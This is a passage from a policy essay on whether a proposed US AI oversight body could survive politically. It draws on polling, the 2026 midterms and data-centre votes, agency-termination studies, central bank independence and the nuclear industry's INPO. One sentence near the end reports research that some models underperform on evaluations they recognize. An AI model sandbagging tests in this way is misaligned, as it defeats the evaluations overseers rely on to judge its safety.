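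Support for regulation is broad too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a nationally representative survey in which 65 per cent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In October a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 adults, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), put the figure at 76 per cent, and at 73 per cent even among people who use AI every day.

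People agree less on who should regulate AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project, asked people to pick the three entities they trusted most to do it. Forty-eight per cent chose independent experts outside government and industry, 33 per cent chose a new federal agency and 21 per cent chose AI companies. Yet a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll found that 74 per cent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026). An agency probably did worse in the first poll because independent experts were also an option.

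A public-private body could benefit from this trust in independent experts if experts clearly ran it, but ten industry governors would make that hard to believe. In the Southern California survey, 71 per cent of respondents did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest over data centres, and 59 per cent did not trust the national government at all on the same issue. A body that combined industry and government might face both kinds of distrust from the start.

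### Data centres and the midterms

On November 3, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local measures. Ohio held 21 of the votes, and some of its towns banned large data centres while others banned all of them (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Organized opposition had been growing for some time. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, an essay in the newsletter Minutes, counts 188 local groups and about $162 billion in projects blocked or delayed.

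Residents had probably already organized in the places that held these votes, so 40 out of 41 overstates national opposition. Still, about two thirds of Americans oppose new data centres, according to ABC News. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that the voters worried mainly about electricity bills, land use and local control. An oversight body that tests models for hacking skills would not address any of these concerns.

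Democrats won control of Congress the same day. In Texas, James Talarico won a Senate seat after promising to end a tax break for data centres, and Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after calling for a moratorium on them (Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Friedman (2026), in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*, reads the result mainly as a repudiation of Trump. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, saw a revolt against "tech oligarchs", which may be part of the explanation. Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats, including one in Kansas, and with a swing that large, nobody can say how many votes AI moved.

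The AI industry funded campaigns both for and against stronger regulation. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the industry's super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and one national rulebook. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Most of the Republicans these two groups supported in close races lost.

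The losses of candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs are weaker evidence of a backlash than they first appear. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that these candidates lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the midterms. But White's later *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) shows that about $170 million of the $250 million came from crypto. AI groups had mostly avoided close races. In late October, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

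The nearest thing to a vote on AI safety was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores had co-written the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters did not reject the cause. But much of the safety campaign's funding was tied to an AI company, so opponents of an oversight body could easily dismiss its defenders as paid, as Jackson's side dismissed Biddle's.

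### The companies' tool

Critics on the left would be the first to call the body a tool of the companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes the dispute over AI as a fight about power rather than progress. It recommends a "zero-trust" policy agenda and sees local anger at data centres as a base for organizing. When OpenAI presented its ideas for sharing AI's benefits as a new New Deal, the newsletter Minutes replied that organized workers had forced the original on industry rather than negotiating it in corporate workshops.

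The same objection would apply to an oversight body that OpenAI or Google had helped to design. It oversimplifies the history, because the New Deal also produced the supervised self-regulation of stock exchanges and brokers that today's proposals copy. But it would still work as a political attack, since the companies would pay for the body and sit on its board.

Some on the populist right agree with the left about the AI companies. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. That year, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed mandatory federal testing of advanced models. Neither Bannon nor Hawley is likely to defend a board on which developers have ten votes.

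### An unelected brake or censor

President Trump is the most important critic of outside limits on AI. He has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News, and said that a strong president was the only guardrail it needed. Libertarians make a more principled case against letting officials decide which software people may use. The magazine Reason argued in November that one proposed ban on superintelligence would criminalize today's AI.

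AI policy has already drawn charges of censorship. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies for evidence that the Biden administration had pressed them to censor AI. A body that judged whether a model's answers were biased would be drawn into this dispute. If it tested only for risks from weapons, hacking and loss of control, it could truthfully say that it took no position on what chatbots tell people about politics.

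On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public statements seem like weak evidence of an agreement. But if the same companies sat on a board that voted to delay releases, plaintiffs could point to meetings, minutes and an actual agreement. The founding law would therefore need to protect such votes from antitrust claims.

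### A moat around the largest labs

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and investors in smaller companies say that safety rules protect the leading labs from competition. Andreessen and Horowitz present themselves as defenders of "Little Tech", though their firm has also invested in xAI. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask who would benefit from them. That October, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture by spreading fear.

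These critics have interests of their own, but their suspicion is reasonable, and no board could fully dispel it. Nobody can repair every downloaded copy of an open-weight model, so an honest evaluator would sometimes hold such models to a stricter standard, which would help the big closed labs whether or not anyone intended it. The body could at least test small developers' models for free and explain publicly why an open release needed a wider safety margin.

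### A movement for a stronger body

Critics who call the body a tool mostly want a public regulator with more power, those who call it a brake want no regulator, and those who call it a moat want exemptions. Jackson faced no comparable demand for a stronger national bank. His supporters objected to the Bank's privileges and power, and after it closed the country went without a central bank for decades.

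The bill that Reason attacked, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, shows what a replacement might look like. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced it in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

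Congress has replaced a weak private overseer with a stronger one before. Until 2002, the accounting profession paid for a Public Oversight Board to oversee its self-regulation. After Enron collapsed, the SEC's chairman proposed a new arrangement without consulting the board, and its members voted to dissolve it. In July 2002, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) by 423 votes to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. Oversight of auditors improved even though the old board did not survive.

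An AI body could be replaced in the same way, but its critics might also remove it and then fail to agree on a successor. Suppose there is no filibuster, and 30 senators want a stronger body, 45 want to keep the present one and 25 want none. A bill to abolish the body fails with 25 votes if the 30 prefer a weak body to none, but passes with 55 if they think a weak body is worse than none. Their own bill for a stronger body might then get only 30 votes.

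People who want strict AI rules could have two good reasons to prefer having no oversight body. Companies might use the body's approval to reassure the public about dangerous models. And if the founding law overrode state rules on frontier AI, abolishing the body would let California and New York regulate again. The second reason is a strong argument against the federal override that OpenAI wants and the draft Great American AI Act proposes, because the override would give these critics a motive to vote with the body's libertarian critics.

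### How strongly people hold these views

Demand for stricter control is broad, but it is not yet a priority for most people. When Navigator Research asked in October which five issues the president and Congress should focus on, 21 per cent included AI, compared with 61 per cent for inflation. The share choosing AI had tripled from 7 per cent the previous December.

Strong feelings about AI are mostly negative. Seventeen per cent of Americans call AI extremely bad for society and 2 per cent extremely good, according to ABC News. Strong concern is also more common among Democrats. In September, 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans said AI's risks were very serious (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026)). A movement to replace the oversight body would probably be mostly Democratic, with some help from Hawley's wing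 of the Republican Party.

Neither party has a firm lead on AI yet. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage in September, but in the AP-NORC poll 23 per cent trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither.

So far, people have voted on AI mainly where data centres threatened to raise their bills or be built nearby. Nobody has shown that they will vote over how a laboratory tests unreleased models. Until January 2029, any replacement law would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The new Democratic majorities can hold hearings before then. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts has promised technology executives so many subpoenas that they will need to "plant new forests", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*.

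The body's natural defenders are weaker than its critics. AI companies would lose the most if it closed, but only 27 per cent of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, so an advertising campaign by the companies might do the body more harm than good. Independent scientists would be more believable, but there are few of them. Hospitals and insurers would help if they used the body's services. Congress might keep the body so that it has someone else to blame, which is also why it keeps the Federal Reserve.

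### After a serious accident

Suppose that in 2029 an AI agent disables a hospital chain's computers for four days and patients die. The oversight body had tested the underlying model and allowed its release. Seventy-three per cent of Americans, including majorities in both parties, already see a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems.

Patients' families, nurses' unions and state attorneys general would demand answers first. Supporters of a federal AI department would have a bill ready, and populist Republicans might join them. Libertarians would say the accident proved that testing was useless. The developer would probably point out that its model had passed. Because that argument would ruin the body while helping the developer, the founding law should bar developers from using a passed test as a defence in a lawsuit.

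What happens next would depend on the body's records.

| What went wrong | What the body could show | What critics would probably demand |
|---|---|---|
| It found the flaw, but its supervisor allowed the release | A dated finding and the supervisor's written reasons | More independence for the body |
| It lacked the access or authority to look for the flaw | Its earlier requests for that access | More power for the body |
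| It looked for the flaw and missed it | The test, and an outside review of why it failed | New leadership or a new body |

The last case is the most dangerous and, given the state of the science, quite likely to happen eventually. If the body had found 19 of the 20 serious flaws in five years' worth of models, the public would remember the one it missed. The other 19 findings would help the body only if it had published them at the time, because a list released after the deaths would look like an excuse.

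An AI oversight body should not investigate its own failures. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can criticize the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Congress tightened the FAA's control over those employees in 2020 but still let them do the work. The FAA also runs air traffic control, so nobody could seriously propose closing it. A new AI body with a single job would be easier to replace, as the accountants' board was.

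### After blocking a popular product

Now suppose the body stops a new version of the country's most popular AI assistant because that version helped untrained testers break into a water utility's network. About one in four Americans use chatbots daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Half of Americans say AI is good for them personally, although 57 per cent call it bad for society. Many people could favour regulation in general and still be furious about losing this product.

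If the body held up a new model, the developer could reach its users within minutes through its AI assistant. Small businesses that had planned around the new version would complain to Congress, and the super PAC Leading the Future could pay for ads calling the body's members unelected censors. If a rival's model had passed the week before, the rival's engineers and investors would come under suspicion too. The president might add that China would keep developing its own models during the delay.

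The best precedent is TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, which claimed 170 million American users. In April 2024 large majorities in both parties passed a law that would ban the app unless its owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously in January 2025. Trump took office days later, told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and kept extending the delay while he arranged a sale. Public support for a ban had already fallen in Pew's surveys, from 50 per cent in March 2023 to 32 per cent in the summer of 2024, as a ban became more likely.

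When TikTok urged its users to phone Congress in March 2024, they flooded lawmakers' offices with calls, but a House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day. The law failed to take effect on time not just because of the users, but because the president wouldn't enforce it. An AI body's decision to block a model would be just as vulnerable, because it too would depend on the Justice Department for enforcement.

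The body would have the harder case to make here, because it could not point to anyone who had been hurt, but it could publish the test results. If 18 of 30 novices broke into a copy of the utility's network with the new model and 2 of 30 did with the old one, most people would understand the difference. The body could also say exactly what the developer had to fix and promise a second test within, say, two weeks.

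The body would also make far fewer enemies by delaying a new version than by withdrawing a model that millions already depend on, as happened briefly with Fable 5 in 2026. People lose less when the body delays a version they have never used, and they can keep using the old one in the meantime. The body should reserve withdrawals for flaws that criminals are already exploiting.

Some of the best evidence might be secret. The body could show it to senior members of both parties in a closed session, but they could not repeat it to angry constituents. Before announcing that it has blocked any model, the body should therefore prepare a public demonstration, such as a video of the model breaking into a computer system, edited to hide the commands it used.

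## What studies of agency survival add, and where the bank comparison fails

The histories of the three banks suggest which attacks an AI oversight body should expect, but three cases are too few to show reliably how often such attacks succeed. Political scientists have followed hundreds of American agencies from creation to closure, and their studies give rough odds. Some of their results don't fit the story of the Banks. It is also unclear whether a body that tests AI models is enough like a bank for the comparison to help.

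### How long American agencies last

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman made the first well-known count in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Of 175 federal agencies that existed in 1923, he found that only 27, about 15 per cent, had closed by 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found a much higher share. Of 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, 251, or 59 per cent, had closed by the end of 1997.

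Kaufman's method explains much of the gap. He missed every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973, including most of the short-lived agencies of the New Deal and the Second World War. He also looked only inside the executive departments, where many agencies do work that any government needs. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) notes that he admitted his selection leaned "heavily in favor of continuity." It followed 63 bodies from Franklin Roosevelt's first term, and only 16 still existed in 2007.

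Dividing the number of closures by the total years that all the agencies existed gives a fairer comparison.

| Study | Agencies | Closures | Closures per 100 agency-years | What counts as a closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 existing in 1923 | 27 by 1973 | About 0.3 | The agency loses its separate boundaries |
| Lewis | 426 created 1946–1997 | 251 by 1997 | About 3.9 | It closes outright, or its name, location and functions all change |
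| Boin and colleagues | 63 created 1933–1936 | 47 by 2007 | About 2.5 | It closes, merges or splits |

If the yearly risk never changed, an agency would have a 94 per cent chance of lasting twenty years at Kaufman's rate and about 45 per cent at Lewis's. Each of the two Banks of the United States lasted twenty years, which is fairly ordinary by the post-war standard.

Measured closure rates depend heavily on how researchers define a closure. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) reviewed twelve studies from several countries and found rates from 37 to 75 per cent. Some researchers count even a change of name as a closure. By that standard the Commerce Department's AI unit has closed twice since 2023, while by Lewis's it has never closed, because it hasn't moved.

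None of these definitions covers disabling. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, acknowledged that budget cuts can leave an agency effectively dead but did not count such cases, which they considered rare. They would record today's Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as alive. Lewis also left out "quasi-official" bodies such as the Smithsonian Institution, so his data probably contain few public-private hybrids. The figures are therefore a rough guide at best, though they do show that government agencies don't live for ever. Glor (2013) reviewed 33 studies of all kinds of organization and found the highest average death rates in the US federal government, ahead of private companies.

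### Who closes agencies, and when

Lewis found that an agency's yearly risk of closure was about 67 per cent higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when the agency was created. The risk more than tripled when one party controlled the White House and Congress when the agency was created and the other party later controlled both. Agencies that Congress created by law faced about half the risk of those that presidents or departments set up.

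An AI body that Trump created by executive order in December 2026 would be badly placed on both counts. Republicans still control the presidency and Congress, and Democrats could control both by January 2029. A law passed in 2027 would need the approval of a Democratic Congress and, in practice, the signature of a Republican president, so neither party could easily dismiss the body as the other's creation.

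Governments also close agencies without a change of party. Boin and his colleagues found that Democrats, in full control of government, abolished 83 per cent of the New Deal bodies that closed, including relief organizations that had outlasted the emergency. An AI body's supporters might likewise decide that the danger had passed and close it.

Lewis turned to design in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004). He estimated how features that limit a president's control affected an agency's expected life. In his model each feature multiplies that life by a fixed amount:

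- A board or commission instead of a single head: about 0.5
- Fixed terms for the agency's leaders: about 1.5
- A limit on how many leaders may come from one party: about 3.2
- Exemption from the usual White House budget review: about 4.1

A board alone would therefore halve an agency's expected life. Adding fixed terms would raise it to about three quarters of the normal length, and adding a party limit as well would raise it to about two and a half times normal. The exact figures are unreliable, because only 23 agencies had a party limit and the estimate for fixed terms is very uncertain. Fixed terms may also protect agencies less now, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court let presidents dismiss most agency heads.

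Lewis thinks insulated agencies last because they stay closer to what the middle of Congress wants, which changes more slowly than control of the White House. He had no measure of agencies' policies, so he assumed this link instead of testing it. He also found that regulatory agencies lasted longer than other agencies with similar designs. They had an estimated 48 per cent chance of reaching fifty years, compared with 25 per cent for the others.

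Among the New Deal bodies, having a board or being independent of existing departments raised the risk of closure at first and reduced it only after about six years. Sunset clauses had no statistically significant effect, which does not support the simple lesson from the First Bank that expiry dates endanger an institution. But only eleven of the 63 bodies had such a clause, and they lasted 22 years on average, compared with 30 for the others, so the result is too weak to show that expiry dates are harmless.

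Carpenter and Lewis found that, among 398 agencies, the risk of being closed started low, peaked at around five years and then fell. An older theory held that agencies are most vulnerable when new and grow steadily safer as they acquire allies. Carpenter and Lewis argue that politicians have to learn whether an agency is any good, mostly from rare bad events such as scandals and disasters. Because closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, politicians wait until its record is clearly worse than normal.

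Suppose an average agency has one costly failure every two years, and politicians close an agency once it has had three more failures than average. An agency with five failures in four years has reached the limit, since the average would be two. An agency with no failures in ten years is five below average, so it would need eight in quick succession to reach the limit. But the model weights failures by their cost, so a single disaster eight times as bad as an ordinary failure would have the same effect. A long clean record would give an AI body some protection, but politicians could still close it after one catastrophe.

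A body founded in 2027 would reach its fifth year in 2032. The exact year of the peak is uncertain, because some estimates put it as early as the second year and others as late as the twelfth.

### Why some reforms last

An agency can stay open while Congress undoes the policy it was meant to carry out. Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* examines what happened to major American reforms after they became law. Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* (2008) describes the reforms Patashnik studied as made for the general public without the backing of powerful interest groups. AI testing partly fits that description.

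Patashnik argues that reforms last when they destroy the network of officials, committees and lobbyists behind the old policy and change who gains from it. Airline deregulation did both. Congress began to lift controls on fares and routes in 1978 and closed the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1985. By then airlines had reorganized their flights around hub airports and new carriers had entered the market, so few companies wanted the old rules back. The 1986 tax reform removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but the same committees and lobbyists remained, and Congress soon began adding breaks again.

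An AI law could easily be undone, as the tax reform was. If developers merely sent their models to a laboratory and then did what they had already planned, nobody's business would depend on the result. The law would be harder to undo once insurers used the test results to set prices and hospitals wrote them into contracts.

The airline case is also a warning, because the lasting reform there abolished a regulator. If Congress closed an AI body and developers spent the next few years building products on the assumption that they could release them instantly, they would fight any attempt to bring it back. Congress replaced the First Bank within five years but took 77 years to replace the Second.

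### The argument for independent central banks

Economists defend central bank independence by arguing that governments facing an election are tempted to create surprise inflation. Employers and workers agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, wages buy less, hiring becomes cheaper and unemployment falls for a while. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in 1977 why surprise inflation is self-defeating as a policy, and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed the idea into a simple model in 1983.

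Suppose the government gains 4 points for each percentage point of unexpected inflation and loses points equal to half the square of the total inflation rate. At 4 per cent inflation, it loses 4<sup>2</sup>/2, or 8 points.

| Inflation people expect | Inflation the government chooses | Government's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | 4% | 16 − 8 = 8 |
| 4% | 4% | 0 − 8 = −8 |
| 4% | 0% | −16 − 0 = −16 |

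If people believe a promise of zero inflation, the government does best by breaking it. People can work this out, so they expect 4 per cent. Once they do, choosing zero would cause a recession, and 4 per cent is the least bad choice left. The government ends up with a payoff of −8 when it could have had 0. If it hands the decision to officials who don't need votes, people can believe the promise, so the government gains by giving up control.

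Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no obvious loss of growth. Adam Posen and other critics replied that countries where powerful groups dislike inflation may choose both low inflation and an independent bank, so independence may explain less of the difference in inflation.

AI offers politicians a similar short-term gain, since a president may want a powerful model released before an election. But unlike surprise inflation, rushing out a dangerous model brings early benefits even if everyone expects it, just as putting off bridge repairs does. A president therefore has less reason to limit his own power over releases.

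The argument works better for trust in the tests. Suppose 90 of every 100 models are safe, and a test passes all 90 and catches nine of the ten dangerous ones. A hospital that buys an approved model has a 1 in 91 chance of getting a dangerous one. If the president overrules five of the nine failures, the chance rises to 6 in 96, or 1 in 16. The hospital can't tell which approvals he forced, so it will trust all of them less, and the makers of safe models will lose sales too. A president who wants hospitals and foreign governments to buy American AI could therefore gain from being unable to interfere.

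AEI's *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* makes a related argument about regulators in general, that governments are tempted to change the rules after companies have invested. The sudden restrictions of summer 2026 give AI developers reason to worry about this. A body that a president could not direct would protect developers from an arbitrary ban and the public from a rushed approval.

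### No inflation rate for AI safety

The Federal Reserve aims for 2 per cent inflation, and government statisticians outside it publish the actual rate every month, so anyone can see whether it has missed. Its independence is easier to accept in a democracy because the public can check its results and because elected officials set the broad goals, leaving it mainly to choose how to reach them.

No comparable figure exists for AI, though Mehta also proposes a measure of how much damage a misaligned model could do. It multiplies the computing used to train the model by two scores between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for its reach into other systems. A model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with scores of 0.8 for autonomy and 0.5 for reach, would get 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Mehta presents this as an estimate, and fairly points out that banking regulators also rely on estimates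 of risk.

Mehta's score would be a poor target for judging an oversight body, though, because it measures autonomy and reach relative to the most advanced systems of the day. If a rival released a far more autonomous model, the first model's autonomy score might fall from 0.8 to 0.4, halving its total, even though it would be as dangerous as before. Voters would have the same problem judging a central bank by an inflation target that moved with the highest inflation in the world.

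Even with a perfect measure of risk, someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept. If a model raised a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, experts could check the figures, but they have no special authority to decide whether the model's medical benefits justify the increase. There is quite a strong democratic case for political control over the acceptable level of risk, but no good one for political control over test results. The central bank argument therefore supports independence much more for the people who run the tests than for those who decide on release.

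### What banks have that a testing laboratory lacks

Profits and loans won the two Banks some defenders, but they also gave Jackson much of his case against the Second Bank. An AI body without shareholders or loans would have fewer defenders, but its opponents would also have less to attack, so in this respect the Banks' fate probably makes its prospects look worse than they are.

The Federal Reserve's history gives too optimistic a picture of whether an AI oversight body would survive. Banks send each other more than $4 trillion through the Fed's main payment system on an average working day, and if the Fed closed, companies would be unable to make large payments within hours. AI models already on sale, by contrast, would keep working if the laboratory that made them closed.

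The body's successes would be hard to detect even over ten years. Suppose serious AI accidents would happen once a decade on average without the body, and its testing halves that rate. The chance of a decade with no accident is about 37 per cent without the body and 61 per cent with it. Someone who first thought it equally likely that testing worked or did nothing should be only about 62 per cent confident that it worked after ten years without an accident. A sceptic could reasonably conclude from the same record that the danger had been exaggerated.

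AI also changes faster than banking. Mehta proposes adjusting safety requirements over weeks to a few quarters, whereas banking rules change over years. If developers released a new generation of models every six months, an oversight body would have seen ten generations by its fifth year, when the risk of closure seems to be highest. Congress would then be judging the body on systems that the drafters of its charter did not have in mind.

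Secrecy is also harder to manage for an AI body than for the Federal Reserve, because outsiders can't judge AI tests by their results the way shoppers can judge the Fed by prices. Mehta cites research showing that some models can underperform on evaluations they recognize, which gives testers another reason to keep the details of their tests secret.

### The nuclear industry's private inspector

American nuclear operators have run a private safety body for 47 years without a serious populist campaign to close it. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They had learned from the accident that one company's mistake could threaten every company's business, which is why Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

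INPO is a looser hybrid than FINRA because it has no charter from Congress and the plant operators fund it. Teams made up of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other plants inspect and grade each site about every two years. The public doesn't see the grades, but the heads of the other companies do, and a bad grade can raise a plant's insurance costs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, licenses the plants and can shut them down.

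The NRC's power mattered at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, where peer pressure from INPO worked much better after the NRC had stopped the plant from earning money. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and closed the plant. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives left the following year.

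The industry's record improved greatly, with emergency reactor shutdowns falling from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. INPO deserves only part of the credit, since the NRC also tightened its rules and operators had good commercial reasons to avoid shutdowns. The system has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, damage that neither INPO nor the NRC had caught in time.

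Low visibility probably helped INPO to survive. People angry about nuclear power protest against the plant or the NRC, and most have never heard of INPO. It also has no charter for Congress to repeal. But a consumer group did challenge its secrecy by suing for INPO reports that the NRC held, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could keep them confidential. Because the public can't read the reports, it has to take the industry's word that the inspections are tough.

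An AI body could copy INPO's inspections more easily than its obscurity. INPO's grades don't take a product away from anyone, because customers still get electricity from other power stations when their local reactor shuts down. An AI body that delayed a popular assistant would be in the news within hours. It could stay obscure only by leaving such decisions to a government agency that took the public blame, as the NRC does for nuclear power.

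The shared fear may be weaker in AI too. In 1979 most American utilities were local monopolies, so they could exchange embarrassing details with little risk of losing customers to each other. AI companies compete for the same users, and a rival's accident might bring them business. They would have a stronger reason to police each other if they expected one company's disaster to halt everyone's releases. Nuclear companies had already seen one company's accident delay other companies' plants, because the NRC stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year after Three Mile Island.
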